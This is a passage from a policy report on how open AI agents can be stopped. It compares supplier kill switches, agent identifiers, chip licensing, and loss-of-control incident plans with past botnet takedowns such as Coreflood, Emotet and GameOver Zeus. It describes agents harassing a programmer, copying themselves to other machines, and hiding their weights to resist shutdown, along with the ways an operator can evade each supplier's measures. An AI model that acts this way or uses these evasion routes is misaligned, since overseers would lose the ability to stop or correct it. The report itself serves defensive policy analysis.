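Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. By the time of his post, the account had gone quiet. Outsiders couldn't confirm more than that, because the operator could have restarted the same program under another name. The case ended when the operator chose to respond, which neither Shambaugh's investigation nor any supplier had forced them to do.

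### Identifiers for agents and their operators

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, had already proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others can use to look up information about it, such as its history of incidents.

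An agent's identifier could be a number that it shows to every service, with a register linking the number to a responsible person. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent starts cancelling other patients' blood tests. The laboratory looks up the number, reaches the hospital's duty manager and asks them to stop the agent. If nobody answers, the number can be revoked in the register, and services that check the register will turn the agent away. Attestation tells a service which software it is dealing with but doesn't provide this contact.

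The number would need a digital signature to stop an agent from showing someone else's. Agents that show no number are a harder problem. MJ Rathbun's operator, who wanted to stay anonymous, would presumably have left it out. The number can expose such an agent only if services refuse visitors without one, which most websites would find as impractical as requiring attestation.

Platforms where agents need accounts are in a better position. GitHub's terms already make a human responsible for every automated account, but that person only has to supply a valid email address. GitHub could ask for a verified contact before an automated account submits code to strangers' projects. It could keep the name private, since some people have good reasons to contribute anonymously. Criminals would buy or steal verified accounts, as they do now, but MJ Rathbun's operator might not have gone to that trouble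 for a hobby project.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. It finds that a company can control all the agents in its own systems, but has less control when agents deal with other organisations, and less still when they deal with strangers on the open internet, where there is no central authority.

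Even operators who want to stop an agent may find no instructions for doing so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and co-authors, published in February 2026, surveyed 30 prominent agents. Several that act autonomously, including Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, had no documented way to stop an individual agent. Some business platforms only let operators stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The products without documented stop controls may still have them, but an operator in a hurry may not find them.

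### Withdrawing what an agent needs

Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible kill switches into levels, from hardware and buildings up to the software and communications an AI system acts through. At each level, an owner can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network company can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or shut down completely. Broader actions reach more copies of the agent but also disrupt more people who have nothing to do with it.

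An open agent's suppliers operate at several of these levels. Even the narrowest action each supplier can take has some drawback, and the operator can usually get around it.

| Supplier | Narrow action | When it takes effect | Who else it affects | Operator's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Cancel one customer's key | Next request | Other programs using that key | Another provider or a local model |
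| Cloud host | Halt one rented machine | Within seconds or minutes | Other software on the machine | Another host or a home computer |
| Code or weight repository | Remove one package or model | Next download | Everyone who installs it | A mirror or a saved copy |
| Domain registrar | Suspend one domain name | Minutes to days, as stored lookups expire | Users of the website or email there | Another domain |
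| Network provider | Disconnect one subscriber | Almost at once | Everyone sharing the connection | Another connection |
| Account platform | Suspend one account | Almost at once | People relying on the account's work | A new account |
| Payment service | Refuse further payments | Next bill, perhaps a month later | The customer's other purchases | Another card, prepaid credit or cryptocurrency |

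These times start when the supplier acts. Finding the right customer and deciding to act can each take far longer. Feldgoise and colleagues expect a malicious user of a commercial model to be fairly easy to block with narrow measures. They expect that blocking an agent that has escaped its developer's control unnoticed would require a combination of broader measures and more coordination between companies.

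**Model providers.** A provider can stop an agent from making decisions by suspending its access to a hosted model, even without knowing where the agent runs. Anthropic's suspension of Fable and Mythos showed this on a much larger scale. But OpenClaw can also use a model on the operator's own machine, according to the United Nations University article *the lobster in the machine*, and a provider's suspension wouldn't stop an agent set up that way. The article also says that OpenClaw wakes every 30 minutes by default to check a list of tasks. If a provider suspends access for a day and then restores it, an unattended agent could be back at work within half an hour, so a provider that wants a lasting stop has to keep the account closed.

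A provider could also refuse all requests that appear to come from a particular agent program. Feldgoise and colleagues list this as one way to block a malicious user. It would stop many copies at once, but it would also block every harmless user of that program. A fork could avoid the block by changing the details the provider uses to recognise it, which may take only a few lines of code.

A few cloud companies host many of the exposed copies of OpenClaw. In CyberDesserts' March search, Tencent had about 14,000, Alibaba 12,000 and Baidu 5,400. If all three had halted those machines, they would have stopped about 31,400 copies, half of the 63,070 exposed. But if 500,000 copies were actually running, that would have been only about 6% of them. Without a good estimate of the total number running, nobody can tell which percentage is closer to the truth.

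The cloud companies would also have needed a reason to act, since they earn money from these machines and could expect complaints from customers whose agents had done nothing wrong. CyberDesserts reports that Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and state enterprises on 11 March, while local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it.

Halting a rented machine also halts everything else on it. Many of the machines found in that search ran web servers, and thousands ran databases. A careful hosting provider could first block the machine's outgoing connections, or pause it and keep a copy of the disk. Deleting the machine can destroy evidence or, as happened with the EDA2 ransomware, the keys victims needed to recover their files. An operator with a backup could move the agent to another provider in minutes or hours, and customers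 on some markets can rent computing power without identifying themselves.

**Repositories.** Downloads of OpenClaw add-ons, called skills, are also concentrated. Skills contain instructions for the agent to run commands, use passwords or change files. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 10% of skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, received 47% of all downloads. Withdrawing one dangerous and popular skill could protect many future users, but it would break new installations that depended on that skill. The skill would also remain on machines that already had it.

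The same limit applies to model weights. A repository can remove a model's page within minutes, but anyone who already has the files can upload them elsewhere. Removal works best in the first hours after a mistaken release, before many people have finished downloading weights that may exceed a terabyte.

Suspending a domain helps against an agent that publishes a website or receives instructions through one. Police have similarly seized the servers that control botnets. But many agents don't need their own domain. OpenClaw, for example, usually gets its instructions through a messaging service and makes outgoing connections like any other program.

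Disconnecting the operator's internet line works against any agent that needs the network, even if its model runs locally, but it may also cut off a family, an office or a hospital ward. Blocking a single address is less reliable because an operator can often get a new one by restarting a router or using a relay. SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 copies at 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address, so one block can also hit several operators.

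**Accounts.** GitHub could probably have ended MJ Rathbun's activity on its site sooner than any other supplier, because it did not need to find the computer or identify the operator. Suspending the account would have stopped new code submissions without affecting the operator's other software. The program could have kept running and opened another account, but that account would have started without a reputation or access to existing projects. When an agent harms people through one service, it makes sense to ask whoever runs that service for help first.

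Cutting off payments is slow but hard to work around if the agent is expensive to run. Within about a week in December 2010, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, lost its Amazon hosting, its domain-name provider, and donations through PayPal, Mastercard and Visa. It was soon back online with other hosts and a Swiss domain, and volunteers put up more than a thousand copies of the site. The payment cutoff lasted longer, and in October 2011 WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue as a result. An operator renting a cluster of data-centre chips would have a similar weakness, but an agent on a laptop costs little more than the electricity it uses.

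If suppliers withdraw service one at a time, the operator can replace each before the next one acts. An operator who loses the machine, the model and the accounts all at once may have no working copy from which to rebuild. Simultaneous withdrawal takes more organisation, however, and if the suppliers cut off an innocent customer by mistake, they would do much more damage.

### Models on the operator's own machine

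An operator who runs a model on their own computer needs neither a model provider nor a cloud host. Whether this is practical depends mainly on how much memory the computer has, because it has to hold all the weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte makes the model four times smaller but reduces its quality somewhat.

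| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | Weights at half a byte each | Hardware that can hold the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A consumer graphics card |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | A high-memory desktop computer |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | At least 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB each |

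The model also needs memory for the conversation and the files it is working on, so real requirements are somewhat higher. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the 27-billion-parameter model on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the 122-billion-parameter model on two. The larger model's name ends in A10B because it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each piece of text. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, since the next piece may use different parameters.

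Home computers can't run the strongest open models. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models for consumer machines trailed the best models by a year at most. If that still holds, someone with a good home computer should be able to run a model about as capable as Claude Fable 5 by about June 2027. It may not match Fable 5 as closely on long tasks or hacking, where open models have lagged further behind than on general tests.

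Many people already run open models on their own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found 175,000 internet-facing machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running such models. Nearly half were set up to let the model call tools, for example to execute code or use other systems. Over 293 days of scans, a steady core of 23,000 machines (13%) accounted for most of the activity. Defenders who wanted to warn operators could start with that core. The scans could not count machines whose owners had kept Ollama off the public internet, which are harder to reach.

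Stopping a copy on a private machine requires the operator's cooperation, physical access to the machine, or cutting off something the agent needs from outside. Cutting the power would work until the operator restored it, but an electricity company cannot stop one program without cutting power to the whole house. Closing the agent's accounts is much more proportionate and may be enough if the harm depends on those accounts.

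Air and colleagues also showed that some current AI models, including open-weight ones, can copy themselves to other computers without human help. If an agent did this, the number of copies could grow while suppliers were still tracing the first machine. However, the owner of a computer that an agent had taken over would normally want the copy removed, and could wipe the machine at once without the disputes that arise when the operator wants the agent to run.

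### Chips that need permission to run

A government could try to control private machines through their chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the think tank CNAS, proposes putting a security module on advanced AI chips. The module could require a signed operating licence that expires unless somebody renews it. The chip would enforce the licence, so deleting a licence check from the agent's code would not help.

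Refusing to renew such a licence would stop the agent, but also any other work the chip does, such as a medical study that runs later the same day. The licence issuer would also have to know which chip the agent was using. The owner of a data-centre chip could tell the issuer, but that owner could already halt the agent without a licence.

Licensing would take years to cover most hardware. Suppose every new chip enforced licences from January 2027, and owners replaced a randomly chosen fifth of their chips each year. Five years later, about 33% (0.8⁵) of the old chips would still be in use. Operators who wanted to avoid licences would keep their old chips longest. A scheme limited to data-centre chips would also leave out the laptops and graphics cards that can already run a 27-billion-parameter model.

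Location checks have the narrower purpose of finding chips smuggled into countries the seller may not supply. As in attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. To fake a nearer location, someone would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a machine closer to the server.

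In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make the US Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. As introduced, the bill gave the department 180 days after enactment to do so. Verifying a chip's location would not give officials a way to switch off an agent running on it.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objects strongly to remote shutdown. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encrypted telephones that officials could listen in on. Researchers found weaknesses in that scheme. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them. In December 2025 Nvidia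 described optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that might put off foreign buyers, but the security argument has merit. Anyone who stole the key to a universal chip switch could halt hospitals, banks and research centres at the same time. Requiring several keyholders, as for a software stop key, would reduce the danger, as would limiting each key to some of the chips.

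Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint for models the size of Kimi K3, since few people own the 18 data-centre chips needed to run one. They are a much weaker chokepoint for small models, which run on hardware anyone can buy in a shop.

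### Plans for agents that nobody controls

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what governments could do if AI systems caused enough harm to justify much larger shutdowns. It separates accidents from incidents in which an AI system resists being stopped. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. For a system that resists, it recommends increasingly severe steps, and officials would keep each one in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

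He groups the measures into three classes. Class 0 covers anything up to shutting down one data centre. Class 1 includes closing cloud regions and disrupting networks. Class 2 means switching off critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. His rule for choosing between them is that the incident should be at least roughly as harmful as the response.

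This rule makes scattered open agents difficult to deal with. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of moderately capable agents spread over cloud services and consumer devices, which are individually unsophisticated but very hard to eradicate as a group. Class 1 measures work only if the agents depend on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and agents on home computers may not. Moving up to Class 2 could stop many more agents, but very few incidents would be bad enough to justify it.

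Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a threat from neutralising it. Shutting down a network may stop agents from acting, but copies can remain on disks and start again when the network returns. In the formula N(1 − rck), such a response has a high c and a low k. A resisting agent could prepare by hiding its weights on many devices, along with a small program that detects signs that the authorities are relaxing their measures. The surest remedy he identifies, replacing the affected equipment while some of the restrictions stay in place, would be extremely expensive.

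His plan starts after somebody has detected and confirmed an incident, and he leaves both steps to other work. These may be the hardest part for open agents. Shambaugh took days to learn even a little about one agent, even though it worked under a single name and published everything it did.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread across the world. The first is to detonate a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics over a huge area. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer considers none of them reliable, and each could cause enormous harm.

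Gruetzemacher describes two kinds of AI tools. A "hunter/killer" would search for the rogue system and delete it. "Digital vermin" would multiply quickly and use up the computing resources the rogue system needs. Vermeer was unsure whether the vermin could compete, and Gruetzemacher points out that an effective hunter/killer might need to be as free from constraints as its target. Its developers would then have a second system to stop. Gruetzemacher thinks both tools would be more useful for clearing remaining copies after containment than for the first response, but nobody has yet shown that either would work.

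Vermeer thinks cutting off the whole internet would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue system, though the system would probably keep spreading elsewhere. An agent with its weights and files on the same machine could keep working through either kind of shutdown, except on tasks that need a connection.

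## What botnet takedowns show about stopping many copies

Police and security companies have repeatedly shut down botnets, stopping hundreds of thousands of copies of a program on machines they did not own while leaving the internet running. They usually did this by taking over whatever sent the bots their orders. The difficulty depends on how the criminals built their command network.

### Three ways to command a botnet

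In the simplest botnets, every bot contains the address of a command-and-control (C2) server and contacts it regularly. Defenders can seize the server, or get a court order to redirect the address to a server they control, called a sinkhole. Many criminals therefore add a domain generation algorithm, a rule that turns the date into a list of domain names. The bots try the names in turn, and the criminals need to register only one. Defenders who work out the rule from the malware's code can calculate the same list and register or block the names first.

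In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others, called peers, and the machines pass orders and updated lists to each other, so there may be no central server to seize. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: P2PWNED*, tested attacks on every such botnet then active. Because nobody vouches for new peers, an infected machine has to accept contacts from strangers. The attacks relied on this weakness, which is hard to design away.

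A defender poses as an infected machine, adds sinkhole addresses to as many bots' peer lists as possible, and then overwrites the other entries until only sinkholes remain. In the peer-to-peer version of the banking malware Zeus, one false reply could overwrite up to ten entries, so five well-aimed replies could replace a list of 50 peers. The defender also has to block any backup channel. A Zeus bot that had gone a week without an update tried a few fixed addresses, then a list of 1,000 domain names that changed weekly.

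This keeps new orders from reaching the bots but doesn't let the defender order them to uninstall the malware. All the active botnets in the study accepted only orders signed with their controllers' key, so a defender could not forge one.

The hardest botnet design to cut off uses a public blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of independent computers store. The controllers write the address of their current server into a transaction, and the bots look it up. Defenders can seize that server, but they can't delete the record or prevent the controllers from adding a new address. They can block the services through which bots read the blockchain, but this also blocks everyone else who uses those services. Because the record is public, defenders who have extracted the decryption key from the malware can read each new address as soon as the bots can.

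### Coreflood: a stop command that had to be repeated

The Coreflood botnet recorded keystrokes on Windows computers for nearly a decade and stole banking details. In April 2011 the US government sued 13 unknown operators for wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. It seized five command-and-control servers and 29 domain names, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*.

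A Coreflood bot that got no reply from its servers carried on collecting passwords, so switching the servers off would not have been enough. Under a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut, the government ran substitute servers that sent a stop command whenever an infected computer in the United States requested commands. This was possible because Coreflood was old and, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains, lacked the check that many newer botnets make on where a command comes from. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the servers had to keep repeating the command.

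Requests from machines infected with Coreflood fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to under 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* (2011). The drop probably overstates how many machines had lost the malware, since one machine could send many requests and a stopped copy would send fewer. But stopping the malware did give owners time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action* reports that stopped copies could no longer update themselves, so antivirus programs caught up with them. Internet providers also helped the FBI warn victims. One hospital network found the malware on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without rushing to prevent further theft.

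The FBI then sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 identified victims. All 24 had agreed in writing, and none reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011). Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports an FBI agent's testimony that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95% by June. The decline had levelled off, and the agent told the court that the FBI could make better use of the staff watching the substitute server. Switching the server off would let the remaining copies run again, though the criminals could not reach them without the seized domains. The share that stayed stopped, k in the formula N(1 − rck), therefore depended partly on the FBI keeping a server running.

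### Emotet and Qakbot: sending an uninstaller through the botnet

Emotet spread through spam email, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers and replaced the malware stored there with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded this file in a routine Emotet update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware installed through Emotet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

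The police file also had a timer, which uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. The delay gave police almost three months to collect evidence and warn owners to look for other infections. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* cites an analysis by the security company Malwarebytes, which found that the uninstaller deleted the entries that started Emotet but tried and failed to move the malware's file. The prosecutors' office Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main says in its slides on the operation that the file remained on the computer in quarantine, but by either account Emotet no longer ran.

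How many machines this freed is less clear. The Justice Department reported 1.6 million infected computers, but that figure covers nine and a half months, and many owners would have removed Emotet before the takedown. German police reported redirecting more than 50,000 systems. *Emotet Redux*, by the network company Lumen, gives a similar figure for an earlier period, an average of 40,000 active bots a day. A takedown that stopped every active bot could therefore have reached only a few per cent of the 1.6 million computers.

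Emotet returned ten months later, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on computers it had already infected (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*). In 2022, teiss reported infections in 179 countries (*New Emotet botnet variant spreads to over 130,000 computers worldwide*). The uninstaller had worked on the old copies, but the gang could make new ones because it still had the source code and a partner willing to distribute the malware.

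The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot, which also spread by email and gave ransomware gangs a way into companies. In August 2023 the FBI announced that it had gained access to Qakbot's servers and found more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Qakbot used some infected machines as relays between the other bots and its servers. The FBI had obtained the keys that protected this traffic and used them to replace the relays' software with a version that had new keys, which shut the criminals out. The relays then directed the bots to an FBI server, which sent them a command to download an uninstaller.

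The announcement gave the number of infected machines but not the number that ran the uninstaller. No arrests accompanied it. In October 2023 the security company Cisco Talos reported that people linked to Qakbot were still distributing other malware, because the FBI had taken their C2 servers but not the equipment they used to send spam. In December Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot in a small campaign against the hospitality industry. In May 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a Russian of leading the group and continuing to attack companies after the takedown.

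### PlugX: an address for seven dollars

PlugX is spying malware that the US government links to hackers working for China. One version copied itself onto USB drives and kept spreading from computer to computer long after its controllers had apparently abandoned it. All copies of that version contacted a single internet address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought that address for seven dollars. Between 90,000 and 100,000 other addresses then contacted Sekoia's server each day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months.

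This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself and no signature check, so Sekoia could have sent the command to every machine that contacted it. Sekoia decided that a private company should not make that choice for computers in some 170 countries, so it offered each country's authorities the means to approve removal on their own territory. It also warned that the command would not clean infected USB drives, which could put PlugX back on a computer the next day. Sekoia had worked out a way to clean the drives, but this method was more likely to damage the owner's files.

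French police began removing PlugX in July 2024, when the Paris prosecutor estimated that about 3,000 machines in France were infected. Ten countries took part through Sekoia's system, which sent about 59,000 removal commands to some 5,500 internet addresses. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had worked with the French police in a related operation and removed PlugX from 4,258 US computers. The FBI had first tested the command to check that it deleted the malware and did nothing else to the computer.

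PlugX was technically about as easy to stop as a botnet can be. The infected machines contacted a single address, nobody opposed the takedown, and the malware had a working delete command. Most of the machines stayed infected anyway, because they were in countries whose authorities did not take part or because they never contacted the server during the removal.

### GameOver Zeus: isolating a peer-to-peer network

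Rossow and colleagues predicted in 2013 that a lasting takedown of the peer-to-peer Zeus botnet, also called GameOver Zeus, would need an attack on its peer lists and help from many domain registries. In 2014, the FBI and its partners used both. The botnet had infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

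Ukrainian police seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on 7 May 2014. On 30 May the defenders began spreading a list of false peers through the network. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that they had also calculated the backup domain names in advance and sinkholed them, and that they took the criminals' main systems offline to prevent a counter-attack in the first few hours. Brett Stone-Gross, a co-author of the 2013 study who assisted the FBI, said that the bots "would only talk with our infrastructure", according to the Lincoln Daily News.

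By July, about six weeks after the takedown, all or nearly all the active bots were contacting only the U.S. government's substitute server, but the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The signature check explains much of the difference, because the defenders had no key with which to order the bots to uninstall and had to warn owners and wait for them to act. Most infections remained even though almost all of these owners would have wanted the malware gone.

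On 10 July, criminals sent out a new version of the malware by spam. It had no peer-to-peer network and instead relied on a rule that generated 1,000 domain names a day. Dell SecureWorks' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* found only 177 infected systems in its first 12-hour count. Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet* reports that within three weeks, Arbor Networks' sinkholes had received connections from 12,353 addresses. The defenders kept control of the old network, so the criminals had to start again with new victims and a weaker design.

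### Sality: dismantled after 23 years

The most instructive takedown since then may be that of Sality, a Russian botnet used for cryptocurrency theft and other attacks. US prosecutors announced a multinational operation against it on 1 September 2026, including seizures by US agencies, according to *Russian Malicious Software Operation Dismantled, Feds in LA Say* (2026). Sality had run for 23 years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its survival to its peer-to-peer network, which dates from 2008.

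Rossow and colleagues had called Sality's design extremely resilient 13 years earlier. Each bot scored its peers by how reliably they answered and shared only those with good scores. A sinkhole could earn a good score and get onto many lists by behaving exactly like a normal bot, but the defenders could not easily remove the reliable peers already on those lists. They found one way to make a peer's entry useless, which was to send a message with a forged sender that changed the connection number stored for that peer. This worked only on machines that accept connections from outside, which excludes most home and office computers.

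Sality also downloaded other programs, and any of these could have repaired the network after a takedown. Before they started, defenders would therefore have had to examine everything the botnet had distributed. Three months after the operation, it is too early to know whether Sality will return.

### Glupteba: a new address on the blockchain

Glupteba stole passwords and used its victims' Windows computers to mine cryptocurrency and relay other criminals' traffic. If a bot could not reach its command-and-control servers, it looked up transactions linked to certain Bitcoin addresses and decrypted a short piece of text stored with them to get a new server's domain name.

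In December 2021 Google sued two Russians it accused of running the botnet, which it estimated had infected about a million machines. With a court order and help from hosting companies, Google took down the servers then in use. It also closed about 1,200 of its own accounts and deleted some 63 million Google Docs files that had helped to spread the malware. Google said at the time that it expected the operators to use the blockchain to recover. A year later it reported 78% fewer infected machines.

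The security company Nozomi Networks found that a new campaign started in June 2022, and could follow it in unusual detail because the instructions were on a public blockchain. The operators had moved many of their servers to Tor, a network that hides a server's location, and were using about ten times as many hidden servers as before. The blockchain let them reach their surviving bots again, but the new campaign did not start for six months, and the 78% fall suggests that the takedown was still worthwhile.

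### What each takedown achieved

| Botnet | Legal basis | Machines | Share stopped | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | US civil suit, restraining order and seizure warrants | Hundreds of thousands | Over 95% by June 2011 | Remaining copies could restart, but without their controllers |
| Emotet, 2021 | Warrants and orders in several countries | 1.6 million over nine months; more than 50,000 redirected | Unclear | Rebuilt from November 2021 |
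| Qakbot, 2023 | US warrants and action by partner countries | Over 700,000 | Unclear | New version in December 2023 |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | French criminal investigation and US warrants | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day | 4,258 US computers; a minority worldwide | USB drives can reinfect computers |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | US civil and criminal court orders | 500,000 to 1 million | Nearly all cut off; 31% fewer infections by July | New version after six weeks |
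| Sality, 2026 | Seizures in a multinational operation | Hundreds of thousands of addresses in a day in 2012 | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| Glupteba, 2021 | Google's civil suit | About 1 million | 78% fewer infections after a year | New campaign from June 2022 |

These shares do not all measure the same thing. The Coreflood figure comes from an official defending the operation in court, and Google measured its own success. A bot that was "cut off" was also not necessarily removed. Even the size of a well-studied botnet is uncertain. CrowdStrike counted more than two million isolated GameOver Zeus machines, at least twice the Justice Department's estimate for the whole botnet. Rossow and colleagues found that asking each peer-to-peer bot for its list of peers, a common way of counting such bots, could miss 99% of them.

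### Authority to alter a stranger's computer

Seizing a criminal's server is ordinary police work, but countries have had to find several other justifications for sending a command that changes software on hundreds of thousands of innocent people's computers.

In the United States, the main legal route is now Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Judges could once approve searches only in their own districts, with a few exceptions. Since December 2016, one judge has been able to approve remote searches of computers anywhere in the country in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location. The second, written with botnets in mind, is when officers are investigating damage to computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to tell the owners.

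The FBI first used the new rule against a botnet, Kelihos, in April 2017. For PlugX, it obtained nine successive warrants because each lasted only a short time. The rule lets officers search computers and seize or copy information, but it does not mention deleting anything. Judges have accepted deleting malware as part of a seizure, but higher courts have had little chance to examine this because few computer owners are likely to challenge it.

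On 12 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had cleared more than 100 servers of Gootloader, malware blamed for ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

The French PlugX operation began as a criminal investigation by the Paris prosecutor, and the national gendarmerie, a police force, removed the malware. French authorities then notified the computers' owners. Other countries could use the same technical system under their own laws, which addressed a legal problem with the Emotet operation. Police had placed the Emotet file on servers in their own countries, but computers around the world downloaded it, in places where no local court had approved the change. Some German critics argued that the Federal Criminal Police Office had exceeded its powers even within Germany.

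Germany has since passed a law to settle the matter. *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reports that parliament approved new powers against cyberattacks in November 2026, and dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports that the upper house agreed. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), allows federal police to ban anyone from operating a computer system that an attack comes from, and to redirect its traffic. They may also read, delete or change data connected with the attack, without the owner's knowledge.

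The bill sets conditions on this last power. Police may enter a private system without the owner's consent, in a way that could expose personal data, only if the danger is urgent and serious, such as a threat to somebody's life or to a large number of people's computers. They also need a court order, though in an emergency senior officials can issue their own order, which lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. Police must change only data connected with the attack and undo the changes afterwards, as far as is technically possible. The bill allows measures to affect third parties if that is unavoidable.

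The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had reason to object to the Coreflood order, which it called "an extremely sketchy action to take" (Krebs on Security, 2011). The government answered that it would read no files and that owners could opt out and keep Coreflood. An opt-out is weak consent, since most owners didn't know the malware was there. But the court's decision seems right for a command that only stops known malware, because asking first would have left the thieves in control in the meantime.

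The risk of damage is harder to dismiss, because a command that is harmless on a thousand test machines may crash an old computer that controls hospital equipment. In a statement on expanding Germany's powers, the cybersecurity researcher Sven Herpig argues that the government should first identify the risks, including unintended collateral damage. None of the 24 organisations that agreed to have Coreflood removed reported a problem, which is encouraging, but the sample is small and self-selected.

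### How far the comparison with agents holds

These takedowns all used a channel from which the copies already took orders or updates. A self-hosted agent might take orders only from its operator, through a private chat or at the keyboard. Ten thousand independent agents would then each have a separate channel, and taking over one channel would stop only one agent. Mirai is the nearest equivalent among botnets, because control of it split among different operators once its code was public.

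Botnets are a much closer comparison when one person runs a large fleet of agents. Somebody who controls 5,000 agents can't type instructions to each, so they would probably use a server or a shared message board, which defenders could seize as they seized Emotet's servers. Agents that update themselves from a common source could receive a stop command through it, as Mozi's bots did, if whoever controls the signing key agreed or was compelled to send one.

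Even a successful seizure of command servers may leave agents working. A bot built to send spam on command is fairly harmless once nobody can send it commands, but an agent with a broad goal and a local model can choose its own next steps for days without new instructions. Coreflood similarly kept stealing when its servers stopped responding. Isolating the agents, as the FBI isolated GameOver Zeus, would prevent new instructions but might not end the harm.

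Defenders also benefited because bots follow fixed rules. They could calculate GameOver Zeus's backup domains months ahead because every copy used the same formula. An agent that lost contact could try many things its developer had never written down, such as opening a new email account or posting on a forum, but other copies would not know where to look. To find each other reliably, the copies would need a shared rule, and in an open agent defenders could read that rule too.

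The legal position also differs. The part of Rule 41 written for botnets covers computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation. It would suit agents that had copied themselves onto hijacked machines, as Air and colleagues showed some can, but not agents that operators deliberately installed on their own computers. Police could still seek an ordinary warrant if they suspected a crime, but they would have to know whose computer to search, and an agent that was merely a nuisance might give them no grounds. Germany's new powers likewise depend on an attack on computer security, so they might cover an agent that breaks into networks but not one that publishes insults about a volunteer programmer.

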